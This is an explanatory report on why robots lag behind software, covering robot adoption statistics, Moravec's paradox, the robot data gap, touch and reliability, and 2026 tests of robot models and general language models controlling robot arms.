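In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) also studied how robots affected employment and wages in 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They used data on robots in European industries to identify which American places were exposed to robots for reasons unrelated to their own economies. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot.

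Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment. The two results do not directly conflict, because one study compares places and the other compares industries. A town can suffer when its car plant cuts jobs, while cheaper cars create work elsewhere. If the American estimate is right, a density of one robot for every 66 workers understates how much labour robots have replaced.

Surveys show that few companies use robots. The US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms about their use of technology between 2016 and 2018. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson, Beede and colleagues, 2022) reported that about 2% of the firms used robots, but that these firms employed about 16% of workers, so robot use was concentrated in large companies. Most firms without robots said the technology did not apply to their business. Müller also calls the share of companies with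 robots "still rather small".

### Would flexible robots spread faster?

That answer supports an objection to using these statistics as a forecast. Restaurants and cleaning companies never had the chance to buy a robot that could do their work, because none was on sale. On this view, growth has been slow since the 1960s because fixed automation is limited, and a robot that needed no fixtures, taught paths or integrator would find customers among the 98% of firms that have never bought a robot.

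Collaborative robots need less equipment around them, so they partly test whether lower integration costs speed up adoption. Their share of installations rose from about 3% in 2018 to close to 12% in 2024, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), a compilation of industry figures. Their installations grew from about 14,000 to 65,000 a year, or 30% annually, while total installations grew by about 4% a year. Lower integration costs do seem to speed up adoption, but the collaborative share was already about 10.5% in 2023, which means that sales rose by only about 14% in 2024. Most collaborative robots still repeat taught movements, so these figures may show how fast one particular improvement reaches the customers it suits best.

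Chinese companies increased their stock of industrial robots by 21% a year for five years, mostly with conventional arms, which is evidence that factories can change quickly. So some of the slow growth elsewhere reflects ageing factories, weak investment and a lack of new plants. Better robots would not remove these obstacles.

The objection is therefore right that a new kind of machine could spread faster than the world's average rate of 9% a year. At that rate, the stock of robots takes 27 years to grow tenfold, compared with 12 years at China's 21%. A general-purpose robot could exceed even China's rate if it worked on the day it arrived, because buyers would not have to wait for an integrator or rebuild a production line. Firms would still have to learn which jobs to give it, and many would wait to see whether it lasted. The installation figures end in December 2025, so they cannot reflect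 the robots that general language models have controlled since September 2026.

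## Arguments for why physical skills should lag behind software

Roboticists give four main reasons why machines learn physical work more slowly than computer work. Evolution made people so good at physical skills that these look easier than they are. Robots have much less data to learn from than language models do. Hands rely on touch, which cameras don't record. Physical mistakes are harder to undo than software mistakes. The last reason has held up best. Results since late 2025 have weakened the other three, and none of the four implies a date when the lag will end.

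### Moravec's paradox

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec drew his evidence from the early decades of AI. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), the reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

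Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over about a billion years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find reasoning hard because it is new to their species, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) pointed out that a skill's evolutionary age can't by itself explain why the skill is hard to copy. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore added a second condition, that natural selection must have strongly favored improvement at the skill.

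Erdil also noted that the human genome is far too small to store physical skills directly. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strength of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100,000 gigabytes. Evolution could have passed on a capable body and a good way of learning, but each child still has to learn to tie a shoelace. This makes the lag look less permanent, because engineers might also find a better way for machines to learn.

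Even the improved explanation gets the order of progress wrong, because perception and mobility, the two skills Moravec named, have advanced faster than manipulation. Sight is ancient, and it was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Legs are much older than hands, yet robots now climb stairs and do backflips while still struggling to handle objects.

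In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against "false comfort" about robotics, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision. He also argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, which holds that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that fit this pattern and ignore those that don't, such as noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. A fair sample of tasks might not show the pattern.

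This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that physical work lags, because that claim rests on a direct comparison of what software and robots can do now.

Moravec expected machines to catch up once computers became fast enough. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, would take a billion computer instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. Erdil's estimate for the brain starts at the same figure, and a single AI chip, Nvidia's H100, now has similar computing power. Robots still drop things, so a lack of computing power can't be the whole reason they lag behind software.

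Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains robot models, thinks robots mainly lack data. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to differences in which skills people have recorded. People write down how to solve equations, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because nobody knows how to put the movement into words.

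### The data gap

Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the *Science Robotics* editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that robot data is about 100,000 years behind the data used to train large vision-language models, which handle both text and images. The useful kind of robot data pairs video with the commands sent to the motors, and the internet contains almost none of it.

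Goldberg compared the amounts of training data for robots and large vision-language models in A3's podcast interview *Ken Goldberg* (2025). Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of data from teleoperated robots, or roughly one year. At two hours per book, a person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read the training data of a large vision-language model.

1,200,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 hours = 120,000

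If companies keep adding one year of robot data per year, they will need roughly 100,000 years to catch up. Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long and calls the comparison "somewhat naive".

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including the reading speed and a constant rate of data collection. If the reader took six hours over each book, the gap would triple. If the collection rate doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. The calculation also assumes that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, and that a robot needs as much training data as a language model and starts with none.

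The roboticist Chris Paxton made a more optimistic calculation in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, published in It Can Think. The target was 2 trillion tokens, the small units into which language models divide text, which is about what Meta used to train Llama 2. If a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, as Paxton assumed, it would need more than 6,000 years of nonstop work to reach that target. Paxton raised this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and repetitive data. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. Adding ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for each year of robot data would cut that to 0.7 years, in a project costing about a billion dollars.

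The last step is too generous because Paxton divides by ten twice, which makes one robot-year worth 100 years of data, although each would come with only 20 years of other data. Adding the sources instead gives 21 years of data per robot-year and a total time of 3.3 years, which is still far less than 100,000 years. Paxton acknowledges that the sources may not combine so neatly, and that the fleet would need to do many different things in many places.

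Whether physical skills should lag behind software depends mostly on how useful simulation and video are for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulation has worked very well for walking and flying. Goldberg argues that it works poorly for manipulation because friction and small changes in shape at the point of contact are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. These limits may be loosening, since Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models learned more from human video as they grew.

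The assumption that robots start with no data now looks the weakest. Many robot models are built on language models, which have already learned about everyday objects such as dishwashers. In *Teach and Grow* (2026), Nie, Liu and Wang gave OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and a set of robot-control tools. It completed 99.9% of attempts on a simulated benchmark without further training.

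General knowledge doesn't replace all robot data. Nie and colleagues say that training on web data doesn't supply the information about geometry and contact that robots need to work reliably. Robots also face many combinations of physical conditions, because an object's position, its material, the clutter around it and the camera angle can all change at once. Five such factors with ten variants each make 100,000 combinations.

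People learn from much less data than today's machines do. By one estimate from the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading AI models train on at least 50,000 times as many. Yet a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. The 100,000-year figure therefore partly reflects how inefficiently machines now learn, and a better method could shrink the gap without new data.

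### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that many humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, and that more of it would not help. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had already found ways to record them without losing what a person needs to understand them.

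Speech recognition software usually doesn't learn from the raw microphone signal. It cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies in each. This approach grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out how much of a voice they could discard before the listener stopped understanding. Nothing similar exists for touch, because people have never had a way to record what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else.

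Brooks then argues that skilled hand movements depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

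In 2025 Figure AI and Tesla turned to training their humanoids on video of people doing chores. Video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation is only a little better, because the operator usually feels almost nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because he is an executive at a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and has faced investors who prefer humanoids.

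The best counterevidence comes from a list of household challenges for humanoids that Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson published in September 2025. Holson then thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. By December, Physical Intelligence's robots had opened and walked through a self-closing door, used a key, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and made a peanut butter sandwich. They completed the hardest task in three of Holson's five categories. They missed the hardest task in the other two because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

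The company collected less than nine hours of new data for most tasks, and it mentions no touch sensors. However, the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. An ordinary vision-language model without earlier training on a large amount of robot data completed none of the tasks, even after training on the new data.

These results are stronger evidence against Brooks's forecast than against the argument about video. Physical Intelligence trained its models mainly on data recorded from robots, which can contain indirect information about force. A joint controller acts like a spring, so the difference between the recorded target and actual angles shows roughly how hard the robot was pushing, and a video of a human hand has no such record.

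The woman with the match still lit it without her sense of touch, but more slowly. Surgeons have operated for many years through robots that gave them little or no sense of touch, relying on sight. So a robot without touch may still be able to do a great deal, but more slowly and with more mistakes.

Companies could also record touch. Daniela Rus's group at MIT fits volunteers with sensors that measure fingertip pressure and muscle movement while they cook, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. How useful these recordings are to a robot depends on its hardware, specifically whether its hands can sense touch.

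### Reliability

A robot that can do a task may still fail too often to be worth buying. Suppose a robot loads a part into a machine every 37 seconds, or about 97 times an hour. At a 99% success rate, it fails about once an hour. The table shows the success rates needed for less frequent failures. A month means 21 eight-hour shifts, except in the last row, where the robot runs day and night for 30 days.

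| Failures | Loads per failure | Success rate needed | Success rate for each step, if a load has ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one an hour | 100 | 99% | 99.9% |
| One a shift | 778 | 99.87% | 99.987% |
| One a month, single shifts | 16,346 | 99.994% | 99.9994% |
| One a month, day and night | 70,054 | 99.9986% | 99.99986% |

Reducing a robot's failures from one an hour to one per eight-hour shift means removing seven out of every eight. Reducing them to one a month, if the robot works one shift per working day, means removing 99.4%. If engineers halved the failure rate every six months, getting from one an hour to one a month would take almost four years.

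Proving that a robot is reliable also takes a long time. By the 3/*n* rule for trials with no failures, a buyer would need to run a robot for three months without a failure to be confident that it fails no more than once a month on average.

Failures also become harder to learn from as they become rarer. A robot that fails once in 16,346 loads would have to work nonstop for about 19 years to produce a thousand failures to study. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in a week, which gives companies with many working robots a large advantage.

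Progress is easier in software because a failed attempt often uses little more than computing time. If a program writes correct code half the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one correct version 97% of the time, and an automatic test can often pick it out. Some software actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, but programmers can usually test on a copy first, which a robot working in a kitchen can't do.

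The strongest reply to the reliability argument is that robots can retry too. If the robot in the example notices each failure and tries again, also with a 99% chance of success, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 loads. It would then need help about once every 13 shifts instead of once an hour. But if half of its failures can't be retried, because the part has broken or fallen out of reach, it still needs help about every two hours. The kind of failure therefore matters more than how often the robot fails, and a robot with a 99% success rate could be useful if it always noticed its failures and left the part intact and within reach.

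Researchers have not given much attention to safe stopping and recovery. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) classified 21 groups of methods for making robot models work across different machines by the main kind of work each left to be done on a new robot. Safe stopping and recovery was not the main remaining problem for any group. The paper interprets this as a sign that recovery is not yet a central research goal, not that the problem has been solved.

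A robot has to be more reliable where its failures do more harm. Goldberg says that a warehouse can tolerate a robot failing several percent of its grasps, because workers already pick up dropped boxes routinely. A dropped silicon wafer can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a robot that spills hot soup on someone can injure them. This suggests that general-purpose robots will reach warehouses well before they care for frail people at home.

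Practice may also make robots more reliable. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method in which a robot learns from demonstrations, then from a person's corrections, and finally from its own attempts. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, one of its customers, Ultra, reported that a robot had packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, a person still controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

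### Data or engineering

Roboticists disagree about whether more data will bring this kind of reliability. At a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the exchange under that title in *Science Robotics*.

Rus and Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that these fail in the outside world, where no one can write equations for folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own errors, a behaviour that engineers had previously had to program by hand.

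Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for mathematical models. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," Kaelbling said. Billard pointed out that real-world robot data is scarce while the variety of tasks is endless. Animesh Garg wanted to combine models with data, because robots trained only on raw data struggled with rare cases that a physical model could predict.

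In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton favored relying on data, largely because collecting it has become much cheaper. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to. But Paxton expects that human demonstrations will eventually run out and that robots will have to gather more of their own data.

Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually prevail, so the dispute is mostly about what to do until then. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at one job, selling them, and training better models on the data they collect at work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells machines that sort parcels. The machines drop a few parcels an hour, and people step in to help. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data, far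 more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's calculation. A model trained on 1% of that data picks up parcels more accurately than the company's earlier model.

It is less clear that this data will lead to general-purpose robots, because all 22 years of it come from handling parcels. Ambi's next product stacks parcels on pallets, which is a small step from sorting them. It learned to do this largely through trial and error in simulation, with the recorded data helping to model the parcels' shapes. This gives little reason to think that a parcel robot's experience would help it button a shirt.

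A third position is that the world already has enough physical experience but robots can't use it. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, argue that larger vision-language-action models trained on more robot demonstrations will not be enough. Videos of people working show what the task is and whether it succeeds, but not which motor commands a robot should send. The paper calls for four missing tools:

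- software that labels the actions in ordinary video
- a way to convert human movements into movements for a particular robot
- models that predict the physical results of an action in three dimensions
- a way to judge from video and language whether a task is going well

The proposal is partly consistent with scaling, since all four tools would give models more to learn from. The paper does not show that the tools would work. Its claim is strongest for models that learn from robot demonstrations. It is weaker for general language models that control robots through separate tools, because these models can learn about tasks from text and leave the exact movements to conventional software.

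Asked in 2026 when humanoids would be ready for factories, Goldberg answered "not in five, probably not in 10" years (Tuddenham, *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*). This forecast is based on a similar assumption, that robots have to build up experience one job at a time. A language model that can control an unfamiliar robot without first training on it could skip many of those jobs, but it would still have to cut its failures from one an hour to one a month.

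## Laboratory tests of models trained on robot data

Models trained on robot data can now do a few household chores in homes they have never seen, but they fail almost half the time. On tests that cover many different tasks, even the best fail about nine times in ten. People steering the same robot arms by remote control completed every real-world task in one of these tests, so the failures come from the software rather than the arms. More varied training data seems to help more than extra hours of similar data, although the largest experiment increased both at once.

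### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, because it has already learned about everyday objects from the web. They then train it on recorded demonstrations, most of them made by people steering a robot. Each recording pairs the camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", with the commands the operator sent to the motors. Training adjusts the model to predict those commands more accurately from the images and instruction.

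The model predicts a short sequence of movements for a faster controller to carry out. Many models start from a random path and refine it in several steps until it resembles one that a person might have taken. Predicting the average of the demonstrations would not work, because if half the operators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path would go through the vase.

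Researchers arrived at this design in stages. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), between 2018 and 2021 researchers used language and vision models only to recognise objects and interpret requests, and separate hand-engineered software moved the robot. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, combined the two jobs in one network. Its engineers divided the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the hand moves left, into 256 steps, and the model output the step numbers as if they were words. Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 completed 62% of attempts in situations outside its robot data, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could choose a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer, but it learned no new movements from the web.

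Generating movements as words is too slow for a robot with many joints. Figure AI's first Helix model, from 2025, controls 35 degrees of freedom in a humanoid's upper body 200 times a second, according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*. That requires 7,000 numbers a second, far more than a large language model normally generates. Helix therefore produces the numbers directly, according to Figure's *Helix*, and splits the work between a large network that interprets the scene and a small, fast one that controls the body.

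Figure AI trained the balance and contact layer of Helix 02, the successor to Helix, on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and then by trial and error in simulation. This layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

### Sources of training data

The data that most resembles a robot's own experience is the hardest to collect in quantity. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks data sources by this trade-off, and *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) rates several of them by cost. The table draws on both papers and adds practice on the robot itself as another source.

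| Source | What it provides | Cost per hour | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images with the exact motor commands | High: a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene | Variety, and usually touch |
| Handheld grippers and wearable devices | Hand or gripper movements recorded in everyday places | Lower: no robot needed | The robot's joint angles |
| Human video | Skilled hands, real objects and great variety | Very low | Motor commands and forces |
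| Simulation | Motor commands with exact positions and contacts | Low once someone has built the scenes | Accurate friction and soft materials |
| Practice on the robot | The robot's own mistakes and recoveries | High: a working robot and supervision | Tasks the robot cannot yet do at all |

Companies are turning to video because teleoperation data is expensive to collect. If a company uses a $30,000 teleoperation kit for 5,000 hours and pays the operator $30 an hour, each hour of data costs roughly $36, before repairs and the labour of resetting the scene. Figure AI instead pays people to upload videos for a dataset of human behaviour called Index. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors had uploaded more than 16 million videos and received $15 million, or about 94 cents per video. They were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Collecting that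 many hours by teleoperation would cost about $1.6 million a day and require 5,400 robots running eight hours each.

A robot learns less from an hour of video than from an hour of teleoperation, but the size of the gap depends on the skill. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate cluttered rooms using only video of humans. Video doesn't record force, but that matters little for navigation, which mostly involves choosing where to go.

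Existing robot data also has gaps. Ye and colleagues combined six families of public datasets, some real and some simulated, into a collection of 972,324 recordings totaling 10,208 hours, an average of 38 seconds each. They list touch, failures and recoveries among the things that future datasets should record more often. A model trained mostly on short, successful clips gets few examples of long jobs and has little chance to learn what to do after dropping something.

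Robots can make some of the mistakes missing from their training data by practicing, and Physical Intelligence already uses practice to improve its models. But each attempt takes real time, and somebody has to put the objects back afterwards.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

The largest test in real homes so far took place in 2026. Adcock (2026), Figure AI's chief executive, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a new model, Helix 2.5. The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds.

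Figure AI first trained the model on Index alone, then made a separate version for each chore using data collected elsewhere. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's report, none of the training data came from the 30 homes, and reviewers checked that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for the chores. The company did not adjust the models between homes.

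An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. Depending on the chore, that meant putting all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, or putting two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place and spreading the duvet flat. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety. For comparison, the company trained a second set of models on the same chore data, without first training them on Index.

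| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure AI's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts work out to 8%. Either way, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The two sets of models differed only in their human data, so that data almost certainly caused the improvement.

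The comparison is less informative about whether human video is the best starting point, because the weaker models began with random weights, and hardly anyone builds robot models that way now. Most companies start with a vision-language model, as Figure AI itself did for Helix 02. A better comparison would have trained such a model on the same chore data and tested it in the same 30 homes.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, provides some indirect evidence on this point. It reports that in unfamiliar homes, and with half as much chore data, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site where engineers had collected data beforehand. According to the report, testers scored the attempts blind, and no test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index.

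Some people in the industry say the model does not generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The test does show that the robots could cope with new rooms and new objects, but not that they could take on a new chore, because Figure AI had trained a version of the model for each chore. A household would probably also be harder than a rental, with more belongings lying about and people or pets walking through.

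The robots were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which folding four towels took more than five minutes. In another video, the robot missed a toy on the first grasp and tried again from a different angle without help. A useful household robot would need to recover from mistakes in this way.

### RoboDojo

Figure AI chose its own three chores. RoboDojo, a benchmark from a group of universities, covers far more tasks, and its organisers keep companies out of the official scoring. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, tested 30 models on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups:

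- Generalisation: doing a task with different objects, backgrounds and lighting, and up to 25 distracting items on the table.
- Precision: fine work, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes.
- Long tasks: finishing many steps in order, such as sorting several objects.
- Memory: acting on something no longer in view, such as an object that has left on a conveyor.
- New instructions: using familiar skills for a goal that was not in the training data.

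The team trained three copies of most models and gave each copy 50 attempts at every task. It supplied 100 demonstrations, about 35 minutes of data, for each of 34 tasks and none for the new instructions. Three experienced operators did the same tasks by teleoperating the simulated robot. The table shows the success rates of four of the models and the operators on 3 July 2026.

| | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | New instructions | Average |
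|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| GR00T-N1.7 (Nvidia) | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Human operators | 87.8% | 64.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 76.0% |

Ten of the models also attempted 18 tasks on real robots, with ten attempts per task. Three people scored each attempt without knowing which model had made it. π0.5 did best, completing 12.8% of its attempts, and GR00T-N1.7 completed 1.7%. Human operators completed every task. π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts, but none of the ten models plugged in a charger in 100 combined attempts.

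These scores probably understate what the models' makers could achieve, because the RoboDojo team did the training and used only 100 demonstrations per task. Google DeepMind used 2,000 to 5,000 per task when it trained its Gemini Robotics model for six long tasks in 2025, and reported an average success rate of 79%. Physical Intelligence used up to nine hours of data for most of its household challenges, while RoboDojo supplied about one hour for each real-world task.

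But collecting thousands of demonstrations for each job is still engineering work. A robot that needs a week of teleoperation before it can pack a new kind of box is not fully general-purpose, though it may be easier to set up than a conventional robot cell. RoboDojo tests what a model can do with little preparation, which is closer to what a buyer would want.

RoboDojo's results also describe the specialised models of mid-2026. The leaderboard has since added general language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and these have begun to overtake the specialised ones. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that the leaderboard scores both kinds of model by the same rule.

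### New rooms, soft objects and long tasks

Unfamiliar surroundings cause the sharpest drop in performance. For the generalisation tasks, Chen and colleagues tested models in the standard scenes used in the demonstrations and in scenes whose background, lighting, clutter and objects they had changed at random. They scored the models out of 100, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. In the changed scenes, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 to 5.8, and that of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which did best in the standard scenes, fell from 22.0 to 1.6. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training on three-dimensional geometry, scored highest in the changed scenes, at 7.0.

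New instructions were harder still. No model in the table succeeded in even 2% of those attempts, although the demonstrations had covered the necessary skills. The operators succeeded in almost 80%, so the tasks were feasible.

Soft objects should be harder than rigid ones, as cables and seals are in factories. Helix 2.5 seems at first to contradict this, since it folded towels and made beds more reliably than it tidied toys. The reason is probably the length of the chores. If each piece of a chore succeeds or fails independently, the success rate for one piece is:

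success per piece = (success on the whole chore)^(1 ÷ number of pieces)

A 40% success rate with 14 toys means the robot handled each toy correctly about 94% of the time, and a 62% success rate with four towels means about 89% per towel. For the bed, with two pillows and two corners to place, the rate was about 90% per item. Soft objects were somewhat harder, but the number of pieces mattered more. At the same rate per toy, the robot would have succeeded in about 77% of attempts with only four toys.

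By the same calculation, the models trained without Index handled about 81% of toys correctly but only 54% of towels, so the human data seems to have helped most with cloth. That would fit, since people often handle cloth and recordings of robots doing so are much rarer.

Task length also affects performance in RoboDojo. The best model on long tasks scored 25.7 out of 100 but finished only 14.9% of attempts, because it often completed some stages and then failed at a later one.

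### More data or more variety

There are good theoretical reasons to prefer varied data. Suppose 2% of homes have an awkward feature, such as a bed the robot can reach from only one side. Data from ten homes has an 18% chance of including at least one such home, however many hours the company records in each, while data from 100 homes has an 87% chance.

Felix and Yanase formalize this argument. They conclude that more recordings from the same few teams will only slowly close the gaps in what a robot has seen, whereas new contributors bring situations that nobody else has recorded. They have an interest in this conclusion because they are developing a low-cost robot through which many people could contribute data. They propose an experiment to test their hypothesis but have not yet run it.

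In 2024, a team at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. The robots succeeded steadily more often with unfamiliar objects and places as the training data covered more objects and places, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With training data from 32 places and about 50 demonstrations in each, the robots succeeded roughly 90% of the time. However, the tasks were short, such as pouring water, and the team trained a separate model for each.

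Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern for household work in 2025. Its π0.5 model did better in unfamiliar homes as its training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test home itself.

More varied robot data can also make human video more useful for training. Physical Intelligence trained models on both kinds of data, then tested them on details that appeared only in the video. In one case, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, while the human video showed how to sort them by colour. Models that had seen little other robot data represented the human and robot recordings as unrelated. As the robot data from other tasks grew in quantity and diversity, the two representations overlapped more and the robots learned more from the human video. Physical Intelligence attributes the change solely to that growth.

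Figure AI got a different result. Helix 2.5 was trained on human data before any robot data and still improved greatly. The two findings may be compatible, because Index is enormous and human movements transfer more easily to Figure AI's humanoid, which has hands, than to the two-fingered grippers on most robot arms. If that is the explanation, companies that make humanoids can gain more from video than companies that make simple arms.

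No published result yet separates the effect of data volume from that of variety at this scale. Figure AI says that Helix 2.5's success rose predictably as it trained on more of Index. The company calls this a scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoids, a term borrowed from the regular improvement of language models with more text. But a larger share of Index also contains more people, rooms and objects, so the trend could come from either volume or variety.

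The company plans to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing within a year, as a step toward a hundredfold increase. If the trend continues, the robots should do much better in a repeat of the 30-home test. To fail at only one chore in a hundred, though, they would have to eliminate about 98% of their current failures.

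## Laboratory tests of general language models controlling robots

General language models can now control robot arms well enough to finish many tabletop tasks without training on the robot or the task. Much of this ability appeared at once, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On one set of 16 real-world tasks, the success rate doubled to 41% over about the next two months. These models follow unfamiliar instructions far better than specialised models, but they are much worse at tasks that need precise contact and often take ten seconds or more to choose a movement.

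### How a language model moves an arm

In each round, the model receives images from the robot's cameras and a few lines of text giving the position of each gripper. It replies with numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening width. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there and moves the arm. Then the model receives new images and the next round begins. If the gripper closed just above a mug and missed it, the new images show this, and the model can give a lower position.

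In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model up to 100 rounds per attempt and three camera views. After each movement, the software reported how far the gripper was from its target. The model had no depth measurements, so it had to estimate distances from flat images. The team allowed no trained robot model between the language model and the arm, and no extra training of the language model for the test.

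The form of the commands greatly affects how well models control robots. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), models scored 23 to 32 points lower when they set the joint angles themselves than when software converted their commands into joint angles. A small aid to perception can matter as much. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues let models place a cursor on a camera image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. This raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten simulated tasks from 6% to 32%.

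Some systems also let the model write programs. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, connected general coding agents to real robot arms that had a depth camera on the wrist. The agent can write a short program that finds a block in the image, converts its position into the robot's coordinates and sends the arm there. If the grasp fails, the agent can rewrite the program.

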